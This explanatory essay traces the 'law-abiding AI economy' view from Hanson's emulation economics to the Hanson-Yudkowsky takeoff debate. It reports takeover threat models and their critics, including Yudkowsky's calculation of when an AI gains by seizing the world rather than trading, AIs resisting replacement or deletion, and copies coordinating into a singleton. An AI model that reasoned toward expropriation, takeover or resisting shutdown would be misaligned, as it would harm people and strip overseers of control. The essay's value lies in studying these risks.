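# The law-abiding AI economy: how the view developed and what its critics say

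## The view and its main terms

In the debate over the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the law-abiding AI economy view holds that humans can stay safe and prosperous among AIs far more capable than themselves if humans and AIs share one system of law, contract and property. Its defenders, who include economists, legal scholars and philosophers, offer it to explain what would stop AIs from taking what humans own if AIs come to do all valuable work and do not care about humans.

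Many people who work on AI safety think engineers must give AIs the right goals before AIs grow powerful, a task they call alignment. An unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers, or humanity, did not want. It need not be hostile. For example, a shopkeeper might install a program to order stock whose main goal is to accumulate computing time for itself. The program may still order stock well for years if the work pays for the computing time. Misalignment also comes in degrees. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent. The owner would still rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the AI would have reason to resist.

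Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the view its early form. He spent nine years as a research programmer and pioneered prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, according to the university's *Robin D. Hanson*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the best-known exchange on the subject, is a decision theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *Our Team*. Yudkowsky is an alignment pessimist, meaning he expects advanced AIs with goals unlike ours to destroy or dispossess humans unless developers first get those goals right. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the thesis of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rests on their conclusion that nobody knows how to get those goals right.

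### The five claims

Defenders of the law-abiding economy put their case in different ways, but it comes down to a chain of five claims.

1. Many AIs exist, with differing abilities, and none is stronger than all the others together.
2. These AIs need law to deal with one another.
3. The same law covers humans.
4. Humans own assets by the time their labor loses its value.
5. Breaking the law against humans would cost AIs more than they would gain.

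Whether many AIs of comparable strength will exist depends on the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff may be fast or slow; Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* describes the slow or "soft" kind as self-improvement over years or decades. It may also be local, with one project getting far ahead of the others, or global, with the whole economy advancing together. By analogy, if every shop on a street modernises over twenty years, some a little ahead of others, the street has had a slow, global takeoff. If one shop is ordinary on Monday and by Friday can outbid all the others combined, the takeoff was fast and local, and agreements among the other shopkeepers no longer matter much.

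That last shop is close to being a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the word in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and even a moral code that enforces itself everywhere, so a worldwide legal order shared by humans and AIs might also qualify. A narrower kind of singleton would undo the law-abiding economy, namely an agent or bloc so strong that no other can check it, so even a world of a million AIs fails the condition if they all act as one.

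If there are many AIs and they do not act as one, an AI that pays for computing time before receiving it has to rely on a seller whose goodwill it cannot count on. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become "consumers of law", using contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with humans and other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) emphasizes security instead. It proposes that AIs should own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need to exist, and argues that they would value these rights as protection from each other as well as from humans. Both are forecasts, since no AI today owns property or brings lawsuits.

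*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post that discusses Hanson's claim, explains more generally what law would do for such a population. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and the fighting harms everyone. Under law, the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour faces a stronger opponent.

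None of this yet gives AIs a reason to include humans. They could keep a law among themselves that leaves us out, so the view depends heavily on the claim that the same law covers both. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post answering the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson recommends making the line between "them" and "us" less prominent and using the same institutions to keep the peace within each group and between them. The idea is that AIs that broke their contracts with humans would weaken a practice on which their own contracts depend. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* likewise argues that separate legal systems for humans and AIs would be a terrible design, because a clean boundary shows everybody where the law could stop. Present law draws such a boundary, so people would have to build the shared legal order. As Salib and Goldstein point out, AIs are now the property of the companies that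 create them and have no rights or duties of their own.

A law that protects property helps only those who have some. A rentier is someone who lives on income from property and does no paid work, like a retired couple who live on the rent from a flat and the dividends from a few shares. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects most of humanity to need such income once robots do nearly all jobs, and names stock, patents and real estate as sources. He thinks the economy might then double roughly every month, compared with about every fifteen years today, and that asset values would grow about as fast. At that pace, a holding would be worth about four thousand times as much after a year. But he also warns that people without sufficient assets, insurance or charity could starve. This could happen even if humans as a group owned a great deal, because that wealth might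 be divided unequally.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi says AIs could own property including land, ordinary companies, the firms that make AIs and the firms that supply them with data and computing power, but not AIs themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He would not give property rights to every AI. He has in mind AIs whose desires persist from one context to another, so he did not think the chatbots of early 2026 qualified.

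The remaining claim is that expropriating these human owners would not be worthwhile. Expropriation here means taking property without the owner's consent and without fair payment. A city that takes a house to build a road expropriates the owner if it pays him nothing, but not if it pays him the market price, even if he is furious about losing the house.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* questions a simple calculation in which a strong agent robs a weak one whenever the property is worth more than the cost of seizing it plus whatever the weak one would have produced with it. By this calculation, AIs would rob humans once AIs did everything better and more cheaply. But the calculation includes only one AI and one human. Where there are many AIs, a thief risks punishment by the rest, and a successful theft sets a precedent under which the thief may be the next victim. Hanson (1994) had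 made the point in *If Uploads Come First* by asking what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. Short people know that blond people, some of them short, might be killed next week.

If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, each AI becomes about 1 percent richer. Even ignoring punishment and the cost of the seizure itself, an AI loses on average by taking part if the precedent gives it a 2 percent chance of later losing everything. In general, taking part makes an AI worse off on average once the added risk exceeds the human share of wealth, so a small human share needs only a small risk to protect it. This protection fails when the added risk is zero or seems close to it. A singleton faces no added risk because it has nobody to fear, and AIs that see humans as a special case, unlike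 any kind of AI, might also put the risk close to zero.

### How later authors change the chain

Salib and Goldstein change the claim about assets. In their version, humans go on trading their labor for a long time, partly because of comparative advantage (the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything), provided that AIs receive private-law rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, changes the claim about costs by applying it first to AIs of roughly human ability, which could not take over the world and would lose a great deal if imprisoned or deactivated. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, keeps all five claims but makes the cost to AIs depend on AIs owning property themselves. Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that parties settle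 on because each expects the others to do so.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence with no law or enforcer to restrain it. The superintelligence takes only part of what humans make, because humans can threaten to produce no more than they need to subsist. This is a much weaker kind of safety, since humans keep working but lose some of what they produce to theft.

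### What the view does not claim

The view is meant to hold for AIs that are indifferent to us, not only for benevolent ones. The stock example of an unaligned AI is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Assadi grants that such a machine might prefer to own the world and turn it into paperclips. But if revolt is risky, it can get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them. Barnett uses the same example in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He admits that property rights would not win over an AI that wanted to steal for the sake of stealing, but he thinks such goals are rare among possible AIs.

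It is hard to tell from human history how well law can work without kindness. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that some of the stability of human law may come from compassion, and that sociopaths, the obvious test case, live among mostly compassionate people. It suggests a better test is how societies treat groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. These groups often fare badly, though probably less badly than they would with no law at all.

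On this view, AIs also need not stay under human command. Humans could sue AIs but not give them orders, roughly as with a neighbor. In the arrangement Assadi describes to AXRP, AIs could earn wages and refuse work. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares AIs to children, whom we allow to grow up, gain adult legal freedoms and become powerful. Giving AIs this autonomy need not mean giving them control of the government, and Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary. But humans in this future would be comfortable and no longer central. In 1994, Hanson told readers who did not want to become heavily copied software minds to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

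Most versions of the view also don't require that AIs will always need human workers. Hanson compares humans in a robot economy to retirees, whom the young rarely kill for their property even though they no longer produce anything. Assadi calls humans in such an economy "pure rentiers" and says his argument still applies when human labor is completely obsolete. Salib and Goldstein come closest to relying on human work, but even they say only that worthwhile bargains may remain possible "for much longer than many expect". This difference matters most when labor loses its value, because Salib and Goldstein's version would then lose a main support, while Hanson's and Assadi's were designed for that situation.

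## Hanson's emulation economy, 1994 to 2016

In "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 essay for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson supposed that artificial intelligence would prove so hard to build that engineers would learn to copy human brains first. They would need a good model of each small part of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, and a scan of how those parts connect in one particular person. A computer running the combined model would then act as that person would. Hanson compared this to moving an old program onto a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. He called such a copy an upload and later an "em"; the more general term is emulation.

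An emulation has a person's skills and desires, so Hanson could use ordinary economics to work out how emulations would affect everyone else's wages, savings and safety.

### Wages fall and wealth rises

Most of the consequences follow from the fact that emulations can be copied. A human worker needs years of upbringing and training, while a copy of a trained emulation can start work as soon as a factory has built a computer for it.

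Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without a job or any of the original's belongings, so the lawyer considers only whether such a life would be worth living. She agrees if contract lawyers earn more than the least she could bear to live on, and she may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own computer and body. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages for contract lawyers have dropped to her minimum.

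Even if most emulated lawyers refused such offers, a few willing ones could supply the whole market, provided there were enough of them that they couldn't conspire to keep wages up. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, even though more lawyers would be working than before. Trades in which no emulation was trained would be affected a little later, once copies borrowed money to learn them. Hanson thought janitors would be safer than programmers for a while, because early emulations would lack good bodies. After many rounds of copying, most emulations would descend from the few people willing to work for the least, and wages would approach the cost of running a copy. He expected these people to value life even when it was hard.

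Total wealth would still rise, because cheap labor makes land, factories and patents more productive. Humans would share in the gains only if they owned some of these assets. In one arrangement Hanson describes, emulations borrow to pay for their computers, competition makes them accept heavy repayments, and the money reaches humans who own shares in the lending firms.

In a purely illustrative example, a household has wealth of 100, of which 70 is the value of its future wages and 30 is capital such as shares and land. If wages lose 90 percent of their value and capital rises tenfold, the household has 7 in wages and 300 in capital, for a total of 307. A household with only wages falls from 100 to 10. On these figures, anyone who starts with more than about 9 percent of their wealth in capital comes out ahead. But the result is very sensitive to the rise in capital, which Hanson did not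 estimate in 1994. If capital only doubles, the first household ends up with 67, and it would have needed about 47 percent of its wealth in capital to break even.

Hanson knew that most people's wealth is their ability to work. He suggested letting them sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, though he feared that many wouldn't bother and would later demand that politicians rescue them. If that happened, he thought it would be better to tax emulations and compensate the losers than to ban the technology. He also opposed delaying it, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, making the eventual change more sudden and giving the first emulations a larger advantage over latecomers.

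The bioethicist James Hughes had called the essay a "dismal, elitist utopia", and in 2006 he and Hanson argued about it by email. In the published debate, Hughes said he owned mutual funds but still didn't expect to be better off, because elites he couldn't hold to account controlled the political institutions. He wanted a basic income for everyone and rules to slow the change down. Hanson answered that the only way to keep most human labor valuable was to prevent most emulations from existing. He also asked whom Hughes wanted to tax. Emulations would have much less money than humans, he said, but they would also need much less to live on, and a person with a million poor copies might count as rich if one added up what the copies owned.

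Hanson had a point that it is hard to say who the poor would be. But Hughes's distrust also bears on whether humans would be safe. A share in a fund is worth something only while courts and governments enforce it, and in this economy emulations would do nearly all the work, presumably including enforcement.

### Why short people do not kill tall people

In the same essay, Hanson considered the danger that emulations might refuse to repay their loans and seize everything else humans owned. He replied that our children could likewise refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, and that short people could rise against tall ones. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members coordinated, yet such revolts are rare. Hanson pointed to the fear of setting a precedent and to friendship, since short people live among tall people and some of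 their best friends are tall.

The fear of precedent depends on groups overlapping, as when some short people are also blond. Groups that live apart have less reason for this fear and fewer friends in the other group, and Hanson observed that they fight more often. Neighboring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments run by other ethnicities, and slaves and other sharply segregated classes rebel.

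Hanson therefore advised integrating emulations as fully as possible, so that they lived and worked with ordinary humans and lent and traded through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas to avoid shocking people, against taxing them especially heavily, and against treating them as property, whether as software or as slaves. The warning about taxes is hard to reconcile with his plan to tax emulations if humans lost out, because he didn't say how heavy a tax would be too heavy.

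Hanson's 1994 essay already extended the argument to AIs "capable of wanting to revolt", in one sentence in footnote 17. He didn't explain why an AI would have human friends or fear being the next victim.

The comparison to short people also understates the risk of conflict in an emulation economy. Short people have no common grievance and would gain little by killing the tall. Emulations that worked for bare subsistence and sent much of their pay to idle human lenders would have a grievance and something to gain. Unless integration went very well, they would be more like the segregated classes on Hanson's list than like short people.

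### The growth model of 1998

Hanson announced a formal version of the wage argument in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). He worked it out more fully in a later draft, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which covers AIs as well as emulations. The simplest model has one equation for production:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labor is the sum of human workers (H) and machines that can replace them (U).

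At first such machines cost too much, so U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person, and it rises as the economy grows. Better computers help human workers during this phase. But computer prices keep falling, and machine workers eventually become profitable. Investors then buy them until a dollar spent on a machine worker earns the same as a dollar spent on an ordinary computer. From then on, if the interest rate is steady and computer prices fall steadily, the wage is a constant multiple of the price of computers. The paper's main result about wages is therefore that they fall as fast as computer prices do, possibly to below what a human needs to live.

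In Hanson's example, with computer prices halving every two years, the economy grows by 45 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent, and doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. After ten years at those rates, a wage would be worth about 3 percent of its starting value, while the economy would be about ninety times as large. Humans who kept a fixed share of all capital would grow rich as the economy grew, but the equations don't guarantee that they would keep that share. Hanson assumed secure property in the model, and the case for expecting it still rested on the passage about tall and short people.

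Hanson also considered jobs that only humans can do, such as serving customers who value dealing with a real person. If spending on these services stays a constant fraction of total output, human wages can keep rising with the economy. In another version, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Wages can then rise for a long time before they collapse. In one of his calculations, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. Good wages would therefore be weak evidence that people could safely delay acquiring capital.

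Later economists are less certain that wages must fall. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the literature, concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and shrink labor's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* restates the case for a fall. AI that can fully replace human workers acts like an enormous increase in the supply of labor, which lowers wages unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate. If wages rose, people without property could still live by working, so Hanson's model, in which wages fall, is the harder case for the law-abiding economy.

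In the model, investors have no reason to prefer free machine workers to owned ones. As Hanson noted, investors can recover their money from autonomous machines that repay their debts or from machines they own outright. The danger of revolt was therefore the only reason he could give against treating emulations as property, at least until he looked more closely at the economics of slavery in 2016.

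### Human retirees in The Age of Em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts the same world in more detail. It predicts that a typical emulation will run at about a thousand times human speed, that the economy will double every month or faster, and that most wages will go to copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects clans to borrow money, bear legal liability and take part in politics as units.

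Humans can't earn wages in this economy. But they originally owned everything it grew from, so Hanson argues in the book's chapter on humans that they could keep substantial wealth as a group. He expects their share of all wealth to fall while their total wealth rises fast. For example, if the economy doubled every month and human wealth doubled every two months, after a year humans would be 64 times richer, but their share would be 1/64 of what it was.

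Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the new world, protected partly by personal ties and partly because robbing them would threaten the legal, financial and political order everyone relies on. Unlike today's workers, who expect to retire, emulations don't expect to become human. Hanson replies that emulations must retire too, because after a few centuries of experience their minds become too inflexible to compete. They can then live cheaply on savings by running slowly. A retired emulation is slow, unproductive and dependent on its property, just as a human is, so emulations have their own reason to protect slow owners. This also supplies some of the overlap between groups that the short-people argument needs.

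However, in a 2016 interview with Klein, *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson predicted that emulations would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. In 1994 he had named geographic separation as a condition that makes violence more common. The book still recommends mixing human and emulation institutions, but shared banks and courts would have to make up for most humans and emulations living apart.

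Even if the hope comes true, retirees may not stay safe for long, because a slow retiree, human or emulated, survives only as long as the fast civilization around it remains stable. Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two of human time, and told Klein that he didn't know what would follow.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, quantified this in a rejoinder on Econlib (2016). Emulations live through millennia in one human year. Caplan supposed that each of their generations had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans and put the chance at about 40 percent per human year, which implies about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty generations a year and a risk of about 18 percent. Either risk is far too high for a human who hopes to live out a normal lifespan.

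Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, which Caplan had mistaken for a reassurance, and that he could say little about what came after the era. Caplan replied that his objection concerned the era itself, and asked what was wrong with the calculation. One possible answer is that the risk could fall with time, since institutions that have survived fifty generations may be sturdier than new ones. Caplan expected it to rise. In his summary of the book, also on Econlib (2016), he predicted that emulations would form a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, and that this could lead to genocidal conflict.

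### Copies that refuse to die and copies that don't mind

Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at the institute now called MIRI, doubted that law would hold even among the emulations. *"Evicting" brain emulations* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarizes his first objection, which he made in a November 2008 post. New models would keep outcompeting old ones, which could then no longer pay for their computers. The old models would resent being evicted, and they might be smarter, faster and more united than humans.

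This is awkward for the law-abiding economy because the threat of punishment works only on someone with something left to lose, and an emulation about to be deleted has little to fear from a court. Hanson later offered an answer in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Copies could agree before their creation to start with certain resources and to have their lives end when they could no longer pay. He added that farmers had long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them. He also expected selection to favor people who accept such terms. In 1994 he had suggested that some people would regard the end of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party at which they had been drunk.

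The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* thought that ending copies would be a huge potential source of conflict, since each would be a fully aware person. But he conceded that a copy with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion. Cheap retirement, which Hanson added in the book, seems a better safeguard than prior consent because it leaves an old emulation with something to protect, whereas somebody must still enforce a promise to die.

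Shulman's second objection was that some emulations wouldn't mind dying. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he described groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation when it was most alert, copy it for each short task, and delete each copy before it tired. It could try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. It could also test one copy's loyalty exhaustively and then rely on all the others, deleting each before experience changed its values. Shulman argued that in a market where wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage could let such groups drive out emulations that cared about their own survival.

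These superorganisms could cooperate internally without law, and they might behave very differently in a war than individuals would. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90 percent of its own members in retaliation. That prospect would horrify individuals who care about themselves, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies and might regard them as ordinary turnover. Shulman thought superorganisms could also send joint teams of trusted copies to monitor one another, and so combine into a singleton. He saw some good in this because a singleton could prevent ruinous competition, and he proposed selecting the first emulations carefully for benevolence.

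Hanson replied that property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains at lower cost. He pointed out that successful organizations enforce shared values strongly in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that specialize in different jobs become less alike, and an organization that keeps restoring one standard copy loses what the specialists have learned. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and applying it within a group of copies would cost little more. He concluded that emulation organizations would be at most somewhat larger than ours.

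This is a good answer about ordinary production. It is weaker on war, where Hanson granted that coordination can bring huge gains, and where one very large organization could do harm that many small ones could not undo. The clans in his later book also complicate it. If clan members trust each other as much as he expects, law has to restrain about a thousand parties rather than trillions. A thousand clans are still plenty for mutual protection, but they could form coalitions more easily than trillions of strangers could.

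### Would emulations be slaves?

In 1994, Hanson advised keeping emulations from becoming property. Caplan (2016) predicted that most would be docile slaves. He argued that neither most people nor the law would see emulations as human, and that humans would choose which brains to copy and could pick docile ones. In his view, an owner's main selfish reason for not enslaving workers is that he can't tell how much they are able to do, and copying removes this obstacle. The owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and demand the same of all the others under threat of pain. Caplan saw little reason for this control to weaken, since the emulations would be bred for docility. He doubted that they would be conscious, and thought humans would be "fabulously rich and safe".

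Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and replied in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that owning a person combines control over their pain, actions and income, and that these can be separated. Historically, owners used full control mostly for simple physical work such as rowing and picking cotton. Where work needed judgment or initiative, or where sabotage was easy, they tended to give slaves more discretion and let them keep some earnings. Because most jobs in the emulation economy would be complex, Hanson expected debt to suit investors at least as well as ownership. Low wages would also leave slaveholders little extra profit to extract.

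Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of Hanson's historical claims were wrong and others open to dispute. Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly in fear of their lives. But Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, argued that close supervision would be difficult in practice, because a human owner who checked on his emulated workers once a day would see them only once every three or four years of their time.

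Hanson had another argument that applies only to emulations. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that the first scans would destroy the original brain. The first people scanned would therefore either be volunteers who expected decent treatment for their copies or be killed against their will. This makes emulations less likely to start out enslaved, but Hanson admitted that attitudes might change later, and that if the law allowed slavery, a single enslaved emulation could supply copies for a whole sector.

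Hanson later offered to bet Caplan $10,000 at even odds that people in a survey would say we should avoid hurting characters resembling emulations. Caplan declined in a post on Econlib because he thought survey answers would predict little about behavior. He instead offered to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job.

Caplan presents a dilemma about human safety. If artificial minds are robot-like, humans stay in charge and don't need the minds to respect property. If they are human-like, they will probably do terrible things to humans. The law-abiding economy requires a third possibility, minds with wills of their own that obey the law because it serves them. Many humans obey the law for this reason, so Caplan's warning about human-like minds depends heavily on his prediction that emulations would become a people separate from humans.

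### Scott Alexander's review

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted most of Hanson's picture in a book review on Slate Star Codex, including the hope that the rule of law might protect rich, slow humans. But he worried that if companies everywhere later replaced all the humans involved in them, the economy could grow forever without anyone to benefit from it. For example, a company that makes car batteries might replace its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms could then replace its human shareholders, and other automated companies could replace its human customers.

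Alexander thought the emulations themselves would go partway down this path. Employers could give the simulated brains the equivalent of stimulant drugs, or control their reward centers, until workers wanted to think only about their tasks.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human habits evolved because they were useful. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people maintain relationships. He also saw no reason to deny value to hard-working emulations, since many of the people we most admire are workaholics. He limited this defense to the early emulation era and gave no long-term assurances. His reply also leaves Alexander's worry about owners mostly unanswered. If human investors keep falling behind automated ones, their share of the economy can become negligible even if nobody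 robs them, although they could still be very rich in absolute terms.

Alexander also doubted that emulations would come first. AI researchers in surveys expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson expected emulations in about a century and, based on informal conversations with experts, human-level AI in several centuries. Alexander wrote that inventors usually get a machine to work before they understand the biology; the Wright brothers' first plane, for example, didn't flap its wings. Ten years later, AI systems do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

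### AIs that are not copies of anyone

Much of the economics carries over to such AIs. Companies can copy a trained program as easily as Hanson imagined copying the lawyer, and they don't need to find one willing to live on little. His advice to own diversified capital also applies, as he said in another footnote of the 1994 essay. Wages may fall at a different time, however. Hanson told Klein that emulations would replace humans in nearly all jobs because they are so similar to us, whereas machines very unlike humans could leave more tasks that we still do better. Those tasks protect human workers only until the machines become better at them too.

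The social part of Hanson's argument applies poorly to AIs trained from scratch. An emulation remembers a human childhood, may have living friends and relatives, and might feel the gratitude toward humans that Hanson predicts in the book. Such an AI has no human past, although it could form ties with the people it deals with. No volunteer gave up a brain to create it, so Hanson's argument about the first volunteers' expectations doesn't apply. His defense of breaks, love and wandering minds also concerns human brains.

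Shulman's objection may apply more strongly to AIs than to emulations. Hanson's reply rested partly on the difficulty of making human minds more loyal to a group without making them worse at other work. A developer designing an AI from scratch has more freedom, and could run millions of copies with the same goals from the start. Hanson's more general point still holds, because copies that learn different jobs may come to want different things.

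An AI without human feelings could still fear the precedent, but only if it cared what happened later to itself or its property and couldn't be sure of being on the winning side next time. Emulations would have some of that uncertainty because they too would eventually retire, becoming slow and dependent on savings. An AI whose developers can keep updating it may never age in this way, so it would need some other reason to think that a law that failed to protect humans might one day fail to protect it.

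## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky over takeoff

An AI that never ages might still obey the law for fear of other AIs, but not if it gets so far ahead that they can't stop it even by working together. In late 2008, on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could get that far ahead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and many of their comments on each other's work.

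"Foom" was their word for an AI's explosive self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's account, a small team builds an AI that programs well enough to improve its own design. The improved AI is a better programmer, so it finds further improvements, until it has gone from below human ability to far above it. Hanson summarized this as a rise lasting less than a week. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years, as long as it happened inside one project. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years.

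Whether law can restrain an AI therefore depends on how fast the AI improves compared with how fast everyone else can respond. Yudkowsky described an AI that doesn't share human values and is the only one to have advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things from molecules). In his example, the AI gets 10 units of value if it shares the technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. Assuming a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, the AI would do better on average by trading only if a takeover had more than a 99 percent chance of failing. The presence of many equally strong AIs might make failure that likely, but an AI with no rivals could expect to succeed.

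### How far ahead could one project get?

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the best ones to itself. It plans to emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. He compared it with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

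Hanson expected the same of AI because he thought a mind's power comes mostly from its "content", the many separate things it knows and can do, and less from its "architecture", the basic design that holds the content together. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Hanson replied in 2011 that humans got ahead mainly because language let them pass on what they learned.

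The two also disagreed about whether AI projects could share content. Yudkowsky observed that researchers designed their systems so differently that two AIs that had each learned about apples would store that knowledge in incompatible forms. Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start with many different designs, as when some cars ran on steam, and then converge on standards that let makers share improvements. He argued that academic researchers have little reason to make their systems compatible, but that companies have an incentive to do so because they have customers.

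Hanson also estimated that a lone AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, because it would start far below one human and would have to outdo billions of them. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was far too little. Yudkowsky answered that the improvement wouldn't all come in one week. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement until the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that.

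Hanson compared AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which greatly raised the rate of growth. Early humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about equally by farmers taking new land and by neighbors copying them. Industry spread more evenly still, and Edinburgh, an early center of it, didn't take over the world. Yudkowsky compared AI instead with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, where the newcomer took nearly everything. These examples can't settle much by themselves, since the right comparison depends on whether rivals could copy the leading AI in time.

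### Small leads and self-sufficient factories

Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* describes how a small lead could become decisive. Today a computer company relies on other firms for electricity, equipment and much of its research. If it has a good idea, it usually needs a new factory before the idea is worth much. Yudkowsky guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it would have lacked the industry behind the machine. A factory that could make nearly anything, including copies of itself, might be enough to take over the world.

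He then imagined several countries with such factories racing to emulate human researchers. One country succeeds a day before the others, and its emulated researchers run at ten thousand times human speed. They get more than a year of working time in the first hour. If they use it to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, they get more than a decade in the next hour, and they may then reach a million. At that speed, a rival that succeeds a day later would face a team with over two thousand years of extra work. The countries could stay level by publishing every improvement, but each would have to trust the others not to withhold any.

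Yudkowsky didn't expect this, because he thought someone would build an unaligned AI first. He also granted that a day's lead would mean little if the first emulations ran on slow computers, at perhaps a hundredth of human speed. Hanson conceded that if one group made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth and perhaps an overwhelming military advantage. But he doubted that anyone would be so self-sufficient. He thought futurists tended to imagine colonies and factories that needed nothing from outside, although people who trade with the rest of the world can do far more than people who don't.

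### Researchers who run on their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) expresses the same idea as an equation. Yudkowsky starts with a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. The man's income rises once and then stays level. If he reinvested the interest, his income would keep growing. Yudkowsky thought engineers at the chipmaker Intel were more like the man who spends his interest, because having computers from ten years in the future might only cut the time they took to double the power of their chips from eighteen months to seventeen.

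He then supposes that the engineers, and everyone else, are emulations running on the chips they make. Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the time that the engineers experience, and *s* the speed of their computers. While engineers are flesh and blood, their time passes at the same rate as the calendar. If computer speed grows exponentially, then in suitable units

*s* = eᵗ

Yudkowsky assumes that progress really depends on how long the engineers have worked, so for emulated engineers *s* = eʸ. Faster chips also make their time pass faster, at the rate *s*. This gives

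d*y*/d*t* = eʸ

Rearranging gives e⁻ʸ d*y* = d*t*, and integrating both sides gives e⁻ʸ = *C* − *t*, where *C* depends on the starting point. Therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

As the calendar date *t* approaches *C*, *C* − *t* shrinks to zero and *y* grows without limit. The engineers would live through an infinite amount of time before that date.

Suppose the engineers need 18 months of their own time to double the speed of their chips. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. They then live twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on.

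| Doubling | Calendar months needed | Total calendar months | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 2 times |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 4 times |
| 3 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 8 times |
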